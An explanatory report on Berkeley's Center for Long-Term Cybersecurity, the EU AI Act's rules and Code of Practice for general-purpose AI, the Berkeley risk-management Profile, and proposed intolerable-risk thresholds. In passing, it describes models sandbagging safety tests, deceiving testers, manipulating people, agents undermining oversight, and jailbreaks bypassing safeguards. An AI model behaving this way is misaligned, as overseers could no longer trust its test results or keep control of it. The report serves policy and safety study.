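# The Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI

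## What are the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, and how could outsiders influence them?

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), founded in 2015, is a research centre in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. Its AI Security Initiative began in 2019, and CLTC describes it in a job advertisement as an interdisciplinary hub for AI risk management in the public interest. Researchers there study how weaknesses in AI systems could affect global security, for example through automated cyberattacks or disinformation, according to Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*. They also write guidance for companies that build AI models, including a risk-management standard known as the Berkeley Profile. Ann Cleaveland is the centre's executive director, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Ann Cleaveland*. Nada Madkour's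 own profile lists her as director of the AI Security Initiative. An undated CNAS page, *Jessica Newman*, lists Newman in the same post, and she is presumably Madkour's predecessor.

Much of the Berkeley guidance covers the same topics as the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. It leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2024 and 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. A research centre in California could have influenced that text in several ways, most of which would have left little public record.

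### How the Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and imposed few on the rest. A model with no particular purpose did not clearly fit this scheme. A company that sold a system for a high-risk use would have had to meet the duties even if it could not inspect or change the underlying model.

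EU governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position on the AI Act in December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models" to its own position. France, Germany and Italy then pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. The December 2023 compromise put binding duties in the law, with stricter ones for the most capable models, and left the details to a code of practice. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

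Article 53 applies to every provider, which the Act defines as a party that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

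Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. In its call for participants in the drafting, the European Commission (2024) lists them:

- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks
- tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents
- securing the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

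### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it. "High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

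Capability is hard to measure, so Article 51 uses training computation as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances.

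The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII has the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, measured directly or estimated from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
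- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

Compute is only one of seven criteria, so the Commission has considerable discretion. These rules don't specify how a provider should assess a systemic risk or how much risk is unacceptable; those questions were left to the Code.

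### What a provider gains by signing the Code

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, must encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The resulting Code is voluntary because the binding duties are already in Articles 53 and 55. Following it is one way for a provider to prove that it has met those duties. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out that the Code creates no legal obligations of its own.

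The main benefit of signing the Code is predictability. Signatories can show compliance by adhering to it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A provider that declines must make its own case that its methods are adequate. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. In its 2024 invitation to take part, the Commission said it would provide common rules itself if the Code proved inadequate. Although the Code is voluntary, even a company that refuses to sign has to expect regulators to know the Code's methods and compare its own with them, which made the drafting worth an outsider's effort.

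### The 2024 consultation and the call for participants

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation and, alongside it, a call for people to join the drafting.

The consultation was the more open of the two. Anyone with relevant expertise could fill in an online questionnaire. The digital-rights group Homo Digitalis put a completed copy online as *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024). One of the questionnaire's three sections covered how to classify systemic risks, assess them, reduce them by technical means and govern them inside a company. Many comment boxes held only 700 characters, but respondents could attach a document. The form had an option for organisations with headquarters outside the EU and a category for academia, so it did not exclude a Californian research centre. The AI Office extended the deadline from 10 to 18 September and received almost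 430 submissions.

The AI Office warned respondents that it might publish their contributions, and promised a summary that would quote nobody directly. It apparently had not published the contributions by January 2025, when Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, requested all of them under the EU's access-to-documents rules. The correspondence is public as *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*. The Commission missed its deadlines, Gorwa narrowed his request to 22 documents from model providers, and officials later sent two replies with 19 attachments in total. It is unclear from the public correspondence whether those attachments included the submissions.

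Joining the drafting took more commitment than submitting comments. Model providers, other companies, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and independent experts had until 25 August 2024 to apply, and the AI Office checked their eligibility. Those it admitted formed a plenary and could join one or more of four working groups. Independent experts could also apply to chair a group, which offered far more influence than commenting because the chairs drafted the text.

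### Four working groups and three drafts

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September 2024. It was open only to those who had signed up in August, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). One working group covered transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing it, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the group on governance within companies. The AI Office had selected all the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who applied.

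Model providers had an extra way to give input, because the chairs met them in separate workshops during each round. The AI Office promised to share minutes of these meetings with the plenary, but not with the general public.

The chairs released the first draft on 14 November 2024. Working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, and plenary participants, member states and official observers had until 28 November to submit written comments, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Members of the public could read the draft but had no form for commenting on it. COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a blank copy of the participants' form. For each measure, participants chose a rating that ranged from removing it entirely to "close to where it needs to be", explained their choice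 and suggested improvements. They had 2,000 characters per answer on transparency and 500, or roughly 80 words, on the classification and assessment of systemic risk, though they could upload supporting documents at the end.

On the same form, the AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential and offered academics a category marked "in a personal capacity". A university researcher could therefore have taken part under her own name, and a list of participating organisations might not show that she had.

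The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They issued the second draft on 19 December 2024 and took comments over the Christmas holidays until 15 January 2025. Working groups met that same week. This time participants filled in one survey on the whole draft and separate surveys on its parts. The surviving answer boxes allowed up to 3,000 characters. The AI Office again promised confidentiality, but participants could still release their own answers. The copyright-reform group COMMUNIA published its answers in *WG 1* (2025), and ACT | The App Association, a trade association for app developers, published its own in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

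The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned. It had 2 commitments for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs also put the draft on a website meant for all readers, but only participants and observers could give written feedback. They had until 30 March to do so through a survey, and the chairs planned more workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The European consumer organisation BEUC released its comments on 1 April as *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025).

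This was the last drafting round. The final text was due in May. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that it appeared on 10 July 2025 and that 13 independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

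Because of the confidentiality rule, the lack of a public submission is weak evidence that an organisation stayed out of the process. COMMUNIA's and BEUC's involvement is known because they chose to disclose it. The drafters could also read and borrow from published research, even if the researchers had never filled in a form or contacted them.

### Who has signed, and what is now enforceable

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list was shorter in September 2026, with 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced before the first list came out that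 it would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models, are also absent from the list.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. During that year, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models.

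That period ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine.

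The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), the lawyer Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to be complying another way. The Office may lack the staff for sustained enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged projected staffing and budgets inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

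A later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It kept the start of enforcement for general-purpose models at 2 August 2026.

Outsiders now have fewer ways to influence the Code than they had during its drafting. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently. People who work with providers can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on the models have a complaints channel, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 56, the AI Office is also to encourage reviews of the Code, particularly as technical standards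 emerge, and a review could reopen the text to outside comment.

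## What did the Berkeley researchers contribute, and what is on record?

The Berkeley researchers' only known direct contribution to the EU debate is a policy brief from the first half of 2023, more than a year before work on the Code began. Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman signed it along with dozens of others, but neither was a lead author. Their more substantial work is the Berkeley Profile, a voluntary standard for developers of general-purpose models, which they later matched to the AI Act.

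### The 2023 brief and the gaps in the record

In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) called for binding duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models. EU lawmakers were still deciding how far the AI Act should cover those models. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation whose staff helped lead the work, announced more than 50 individual and institutional signatories. Barrett signed with the AI Security Initiative as his affiliation. Newman signed with Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, a training programme that CLTC runs jointly with the CITRIS Policy Lab, another University of California group. Two of their co-authors on the Profile, Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, also signed. CLTC itself is not among the nine institutional signatories.

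The signatories mainly objected to a clause in the EU governments' negotiating position. It would have freed a developer from the new duties if the instructions for its model explicitly excluded all high-risk uses and it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The signatories called this a loophole. It would have made companies that build on someone else's model responsible for flaws that only the original developer could find or fix, since those companies usually can't examine the training data. For example, a language model that has memorised phone numbers or medical documents can reveal them in any product built on it.

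The signatories also wanted a definition of general-purpose AI broad enough to cover statistical models that customers could adapt to predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits, as well as chatbots and image generators. They warned against writing particular benchmarks into the law. A facial recognition system can score well on a standard test and still perform much worse for racial minorities, and there was no settled way to evaluate language models.

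Articles 53 and 55 of the final Act put duties on the original developer, with no exemption for a disclaimer. But EU governments had already proposed some duties of this kind before the brief appeared. Barrett and Newman's signatures also don't show that they agreed with everything in the brief. Their own Profile focuses on the largest and most capable models, a much narrower group than the brief's definition would have covered.

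There is no known public submission by CLTC or its researchers to the 2021 consultation on the proposed Act, the 2024 consultation or any of the Code's three drafting rounds, and no known record of them in a working group. Some comparable organisations did publicise their involvement. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published their response to the original proposal as *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* describes the non-profit's contributions to all four working groups and its written feedback on several drafts. Given the AI Office's confidentiality rule, though, the lack of a similar statement from Berkeley is only weak evidence that its researchers were not involved.

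*An Eye on the Future*, the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's annual report for 2023, lists some of the policymakers to whom the centre's AI researchers regularly presented their work: the US standards agency NIST, the US Agency for International Development, the White House science office and the World Economic Forum, "and many others". It names no EU body, but it covers the year before the drafting of the Code began, so it doesn't show whether anyone at the centre joined later. The researchers did follow the drafting, since Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the Code's second draft among their reasons for considering a wider range of risks.

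### A standard built on an American framework

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) takes its structure from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. A "profile" adapts it to a particular technology or use, and this one is for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. The Berkeley researchers also borrowed some actions from NIST's own profile for generative AI.

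The Berkeley researchers published version 1.0 in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update. Six of the eight authors worked at the AI Security Initiative. Among other changes, the researchers added material on models that manipulate or deceive people, on labour market disruption, and on "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during tests for dangerous capabilities.

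NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Berkeley researchers went through each function's numbered subcategories and added guidance where general-purpose models raise particular problems. They marked nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the Profile.

| NIST function | What it covers | Minimum steps in the Berkeley Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and responsibilities | Take on the risk-management tasks that the organisation is well placed to do; report risk factors to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities |
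| Map | Identifying risks in context | Set risk-tolerance thresholds; identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts; identify whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm |
| Measure | Rating how trustworthy a model is | Use adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities; track important risks even when no one can yet measure them |
| Manage | Deciding which risks to prioritise, avoid, reduce or accept | Revisit the other steps before each major decision to proceed; apply controls such as independent audits and gradual increases in scale |

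Barrett and colleagues advise developers to decide repeatedly whether to proceed. Developers should check for possible misuse at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and repeat the check at milestones or at least once a year. For models near the frontier, the researchers advise another assessment before the next large training run, because the previous model may have shown unexpected abilities. They also recommend that companies record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. Companies should publish much of this record but can withhold details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors have access to them.

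For governance inside a company, they suggest "three lines of defence", a common arrangement in risk management. The first line is the research team, which reports to the chief executive. The second is a risk-management team and the third is an internal audit team. Both report to the board, so the people who check the researchers' work can bypass a chief executive who wants the model released.

The researchers based much of this on what leading developers already did, including OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses of GPT-2 and the ban on various kinds of misuse in the licence for BLOOM, an openly released language model. They also invited developers, civil society, academics and governments to comment on drafts.

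### Who in the supply chain should act

The most general of the nine steps comes under the NIST subcategory Govern 2.1 and recurs throughout the Profile. Under this step, a company should take responsibility for a task if it has, or reasonably believes it might have, enough information and ability to act constructively, or substantially more of both than others in the chain. The opportunity to develop that ability also counts, so a developer can't avoid responsibility for a task just because it hasn't yet built the necessary team or tools.

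Suppose one company trains a language model and another adapts it to screen job applicants. The first company has the training data and direct access to the model, so it should test for dangerous capabilities, anticipate misuse, take precautions and pass on what it learns. The second company knows how employers will use the product, so it should assess the risks of that use. It should also request any information it lacks and report serious flaws or near-misses to the first company, since the same flaw may affect other products.

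If the second company substantially extends the model with further training, it should also consider the guidance for original developers, because the adapted model may be able to do things the original couldn't. Two companies can also be responsible for the same task, which guards against each leaving it to the other. The drawback is that "substantially greater" ability is a matter of judgment, and because the standard is voluntary, no authority can settle a disagreement.

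This resembles the 2023 brief's argument about disclaimers, that whoever can find and fix a problem should have to do so. But the signatories wanted lawmakers to impose that responsibility, while the Profile relies on companies to accept it.

### Fitting the Profile to EU law

The Berkeley researchers wanted the Profile to help companies comply with the AI Act. They tell developers to check whether Articles 53 and 55 apply to them, and note that the codes of practice under Article 56 will give further guidance. They also prepared a separate document that maps the Profile's guidance to relevant clauses of the Act and of ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management. For version 1.1 they updated the mapping to include the finalised Act. A company that already follows the Profile could use the mapping to see which of its practices relate to which legal duties, though the mapping,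 unlike the Code, has no legal standing.

Version 1.1 mostly refers to general-purpose AI "models", the term used in the Act's rules, whereas version 1.0 mostly referred to "systems". The researchers say they changed the term because they were focusing more on the original developers. They describe their use of "general-purpose AI model" as very similar to the Act's, and their term "frontier model" as approximately equivalent to the Act's category of models with systemic risk.

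The second match is loose because Barrett and colleagues define frontier models as the largest and most capable ones, typically at or near the industry's record for size, training or ability, whereas the Act's compute threshold does not rise with that record. The Profile listed Llama 3.1 405B as a frontier model in August 2024. The model is no longer close to the industry's record, but it is still above the EU threshold.

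Barrett and colleagues openly wanted regulators to use their work. They describe the Profile as part of "soft law", norms that are not legally binding but that companies have incentives to follow and regulators can consider when writing "hard law". They also hoped that aligning it with the AI Act and other rules would encourage similar practices across jurisdictions. These statements don't show that anyone at the AI Office read the Profile. Work on version 1.1 ended before the chairs drafted the final Code, so the Profile can't have been a response to that text.

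### Unreleased models and open weights

The Profile covers some models that largely fall outside the Act's rules. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its duties centre on providers that place a model on the EU market. Barrett and colleagues deliberately included research projects and models that a company plans to use only internally because, they argue, many of the risks don't depend on a public release. An employee, or anyone else with access, could misuse an internal model. The Profile therefore assigns early-stage risks to the developer even when it has no plans to share the model.

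The Profile also applies the same guidance to open and closed models, with no equivalent of the Act's exemptions for open-source providers. It adds a recommendation for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but can't recall one after thousands of people have downloaded it or someone has stolen and distributed its parameters.

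The recommended precaution is a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through a service it controls and watches for problems. The developer should release the parameters only if no substantial risks or harms emerge over a sufficient period and it has enough confidence in its safeguards against accidents and misuse. The largest and most capable models should get the longest and deepest evaluation, because their dangerous capabilities can take time to discover.

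Barrett and colleagues accept that openness has value, including for safety, since it allows more people to inspect a model. They argue that developers can provide many of the same benefits in other ways, such as publishing more information or releasing the parameters of smaller models. Their test for a full release is hard to apply because they don't specify how long a "sufficient" period is. A trial on the developer's servers may also underestimate the risks, because users who later download the model can remove its safeguards.

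### Stated limitations and later versions

The researchers' main caveat is that they wrote for model developers. A hospital or bank that uses a model would need further guidance for its own sector, and even a developer would need other standards for matters such as office network security. They also warn that good practice in the field is still immature. Where the literature, industry experience and outside comments were not enough, they relied on their own judgment, and they expected to revise the results substantially. Some choices reduce one set of risks but increase another, and open release is among the hardest of these.

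Madkour posted version 1.1 of the general-purpose Profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025), to a preprint server on 30 June 2025, ten days before the final Code came out. There is no known later version that deals with the final Code.

In February 2026 the group published a companion profile for AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile also builds on the NIST framework and sorts agents into six levels, from no autonomy to full autonomy. Under the profile, agents at the top two levels need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown. The researchers again divide responsibility along the supply chain, this time among model developers, vendors, business customers and end users.

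Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) credits the new profile with identifying real risks, such as agents that undermine human oversight, but objects that its controls rely on conditions those risks would destroy. The Berkeley researchers concede part of the point, acknowledging, according to PPC Land, that methods designed for single models may be inadequate for agents that use tools and work with one another.

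## When did the Berkeley researchers think a model's risk becomes intolerable?

The Berkeley Profile asks developers to set thresholds for the risks they will tolerate. In February 2025, five months before the final Code came out, Raman and colleagues proposed some of those thresholds. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, a model crosses their threshold when it becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than ordinary sources such as internet searches. Their thresholds for social harms such as discrimination are much less precise.

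The idea of an intolerable risk threshold came from industry commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The EU and 27 countries said they would also define such thresholds before a summit in France in February 2025.

### Eight kinds of risk

Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or of an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause could be deliberate misuse, a malfunction, a chain of unintended consequences or several failures at once. They chose eight categories, which they don't consider exhaustive:

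- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning a loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception, including of the people who test the model
- toxicity, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption, such as mass unemployment

A working paper that the group published in November 2024 was narrower, covering only malicious uses, which it defined by what a model can do. The researchers then received comments by email and held a workshop on 16 December, three days before the second draft of the Code came out. Raman and colleagues cite both the draft and their workshops as reasons to think that the likeliest harms, such as large-scale algorithmic discrimination and automation that causes widespread economic losses, would build up gradually as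 AI systems spread through critical fields. On this point, the documented influence is that of the Code on the Berkeley researchers.

### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold can be based on the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities or the risk it poses. A compute threshold is the easiest to apply, and Raman and colleagues consider it a useful first filter for finding models that need closer examination. But better data or a better design can make a model more capable without more compute.

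A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, such as whether it lets a novice perform a dangerous task nearly as well as an expert. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used capability thresholds in their safety policies. A risk threshold is based on both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. For a hypothetical example, a regulator might set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills over 1,000 people.

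Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. A model with millions of anonymous users is riskier than an equally capable one that only a few vetted laboratories can use. A company that sets a capability threshold is therefore judging how much risk is acceptable, even if it never says so. Raman and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including the setting in which people will use the model.

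Other researchers had argued for defining thresholds mainly in terms of risk, because risk is what society ultimately cares about. Raman and colleagues acknowledge the objection that nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe well enough to do this, and they give an example from outside AI. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The top of that range is 23 times the bottom, and critics disputed the assumptions behind it.

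The Berkeley researchers recommend aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds and erring on the side of safety, because the harm could happen before better evidence arrives. This is a good reason to set some threshold now, but it doesn't show that any particular number is right. The number matters a great deal because the researchers hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. A threshold that is too low will therefore block some models whose benefits would have outweighed their risks. A company could use rough risk estimates to choose its capability thresholds and then rely on capability tests for individual decisions, but the errors in the estimates would still carry over into the thresholds.

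It was still unclear later that year which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts.

### What counts as a "substantial" increase

The researchers' most precise thresholds are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rely on "human uplift" studies. One group of volunteers works on a task with only the internet, while another group also has the AI model. Experts score the results, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the uplift. The experts don't need to estimate how often real attacks would occur.

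Raman and colleagues would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage. A 25-point rise in the accuracy or completeness of the attacker's plans would also count. When testers compare the model's users with human experts, the threshold is halfway between the novice and expert levels, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

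The researchers set the threshold above the smallest detectable increase. A large enough study can detect a trivial effect, and developers would have less reason to run sensitive tests if any positive result could block a release. A small increase should instead lead to more testing and work on safeguards.

They also didn't want to wait for a "severe" increase, such as a model that brings novices up to expert level. Testers may miss some of what a model can do, and users may later make it more capable by giving it tools or training it further. The safety margin between "substantial" and "severe" allows for both possibilities. It matters most for open-weight models, which are the easiest to modify.

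The 25-point figure matches the "yellow line" that Anthropic used in its CBRN tests. Anthropic's higher "red line" was the point at which a non-expert could reach expert level. Anthropic described this as a substantial lowering of barriers, whereas the Berkeley researchers would call it severe. The researchers conclude that Anthropic was willing to tolerate more risk than they were.

The researchers don't use their terms entirely consistently. They recommend setting the threshold for intolerable risk at roughly the "substantial" level, but a footnote describes a substantial increase as a "critical" level of risk, distinctly lower than an intolerable one. They probably mean that developers should act at the substantial level so that the risk never becomes truly intolerable.

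### When the test result is uncertain

Uplift studies are often small, so chance can affect the result. Raman and colleagues say developers can either check that the average uplift is below the threshold or apply a stricter test, which also requires the upper end of its confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) to be below the threshold.

Suppose that 50 volunteers take part in a study, 25 with the model and 25 without. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, apart from the 25-point threshold. The group without the model scores 40 out of 100 on average and the group with it scores 58, an uplift of 18 points. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the uplift is:

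20 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 5.7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from roughly 7 to 29 points. The model passes the first test, because 18 is below 25, but fails the second, because the true uplift could plausibly be 29.

In this situation, the researchers say, the developer should collect more data. With 100 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 2.8 points. If the average is still 18, the interval runs from about 12 to 24 and the model passes both tests. If the average is 22, the interval runs from about 16 to 28 and the result is still inconclusive. Their advice to err on the side of safety suggests that the developer should delay the release in the meantime, though the rule about collecting more data doesn't require this.

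### Safeguards and other companies' models

Raman and colleagues say that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, even if the developer of a dangerous model argues that they prevent misuse. At the time, they considered virtually all safeguards unreliable, since users could bypass them with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, or remove them with further training. They also want testers to have a version of the model that doesn't need jailbreaking, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

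This seems to conflict with the Seoul definition the researchers adopt, under which a severe risk is intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The two are compatible if a safeguard that users can easily bypass doesn't count as adequate. A developer with much stronger safeguards would have a better case for including them in the risk assessment, particularly if it runs the model only on its own servers.

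Another common defence of a release is that similar models are already available, so one more adds little "marginal risk". The researchers accept marginal risk as a useful measure when the baseline is something like internet search. They object to using the latest models as the baseline, because each release would then make the next one easier to justify. For example, if five successive models each add 5 points of uplift over the previous one, every step looks small, but the fifth model is 25 points above the original baseline. Anthropic avoided this problem in its October 2024 policy by comparing its models with the information available online in about 2023.

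Raman and colleagues argue that an existing danger doesn't excuse adding to it. In particular, they reject judging an open-weight model only against the developer's previous one, because an open-weight release is permanent, whereas a company can later withdraw a hosted model. Even so, withholding a model may prevent little harm if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one.

### Who should set the limits

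Raman and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. People disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and those who bear the harm may judge it very differently from those who profit from the model. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. The researchers want academics and civil society to assess the severity of systemic risks, governments to set the acceptable level of harm, and developers to keep their models below it.

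Developers would also have to show that a model is safe before release, instead of leaving regulators to show that it is dangerous. They would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument supported by test results and other evidence. Governments would need enough expertise to check these arguments. The researchers admit that a safety case is hard to write for a general-purpose model, because the model's capabilities can interact and customers may use it in unexpected ways.

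As evidence for outside limits, the Berkeley researchers cite a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). The survey team invited 303 experts, and 76 (25%) completed the survey. They rated the effectiveness of 27 safety measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other public health risks, and harmful bias. The team asked them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised the companies.

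One of the measures combined thresholds set by a third party with preparations to halt development and deployment immediately after a breach. Depending on the risk, between 51% and 78% of respondents agreed that this would be effective. Raman and colleagues overstate this result by reporting it as agreement that third parties need to set the thresholds. Respondents rated a measure that already included a third party, and were not asked to compare it with thresholds set by companies.

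The researchers also report that almost 97% of the experts considered an immediate halt "certainly technically feasible", but that figure is the share who did not mark the measure as infeasible. Uuk and colleagues warn that a high effectiveness score doesn't mean an expert supports adopting a measure, since their survey didn't fully consider costs.

People from industry also made up only 8% of respondents, compared with 17% of those invited. The survey team included thresholds among its eight recommended measures, but incident reporting scored higher, at 70% to 91%. The survey isn't entirely independent of Berkeley's earlier work, because the team listed the 2023 version of the Berkeley Profile among its sources for the threshold measure, though respondents didn't see those sources. Rishi Bommasani, who co-authored the survey, was later involved in the Code, but the paper describes the survey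 as entirely unrelated to that work.

### From weapons to unemployment

The thresholds for the eight categories vary widely in how easy they would be to apply. Raman and colleagues call them conservative and expect others to add likelihoods and explicit limits. Some of their examples still have "x%" where a number would go. Three of the categories show the range:

| Category | What the researchers fear | Recommended threshold |
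|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accidents or attacks with mass casualties | The model is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than baseline sources such as the internet and scientific literature |
| Discrimination | Large-scale loss of opportunities for marginalised groups, for example through biased credit scoring | Bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes |
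| Socioeconomic disruption | Sudden job losses and greater inequality | The system can displace many jobs without adequate mitigations such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to subsist |

A developer can test for the first threshold before release. The second relies on industry standards, which is odd because the researchers don't want industry to set the limits. They also suggest a more concrete check, comparing how often different groups receive a favourable outcome. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 between two groups' rates typically indicates little disparity, although this check can miss people who face more than one kind of discrimination. The third threshold depends partly on government policy, which the developer doesn't control. The same model could be intolerable in a country with no safety net but acceptable in one with a generous basic income.

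### A model that deceives its testers

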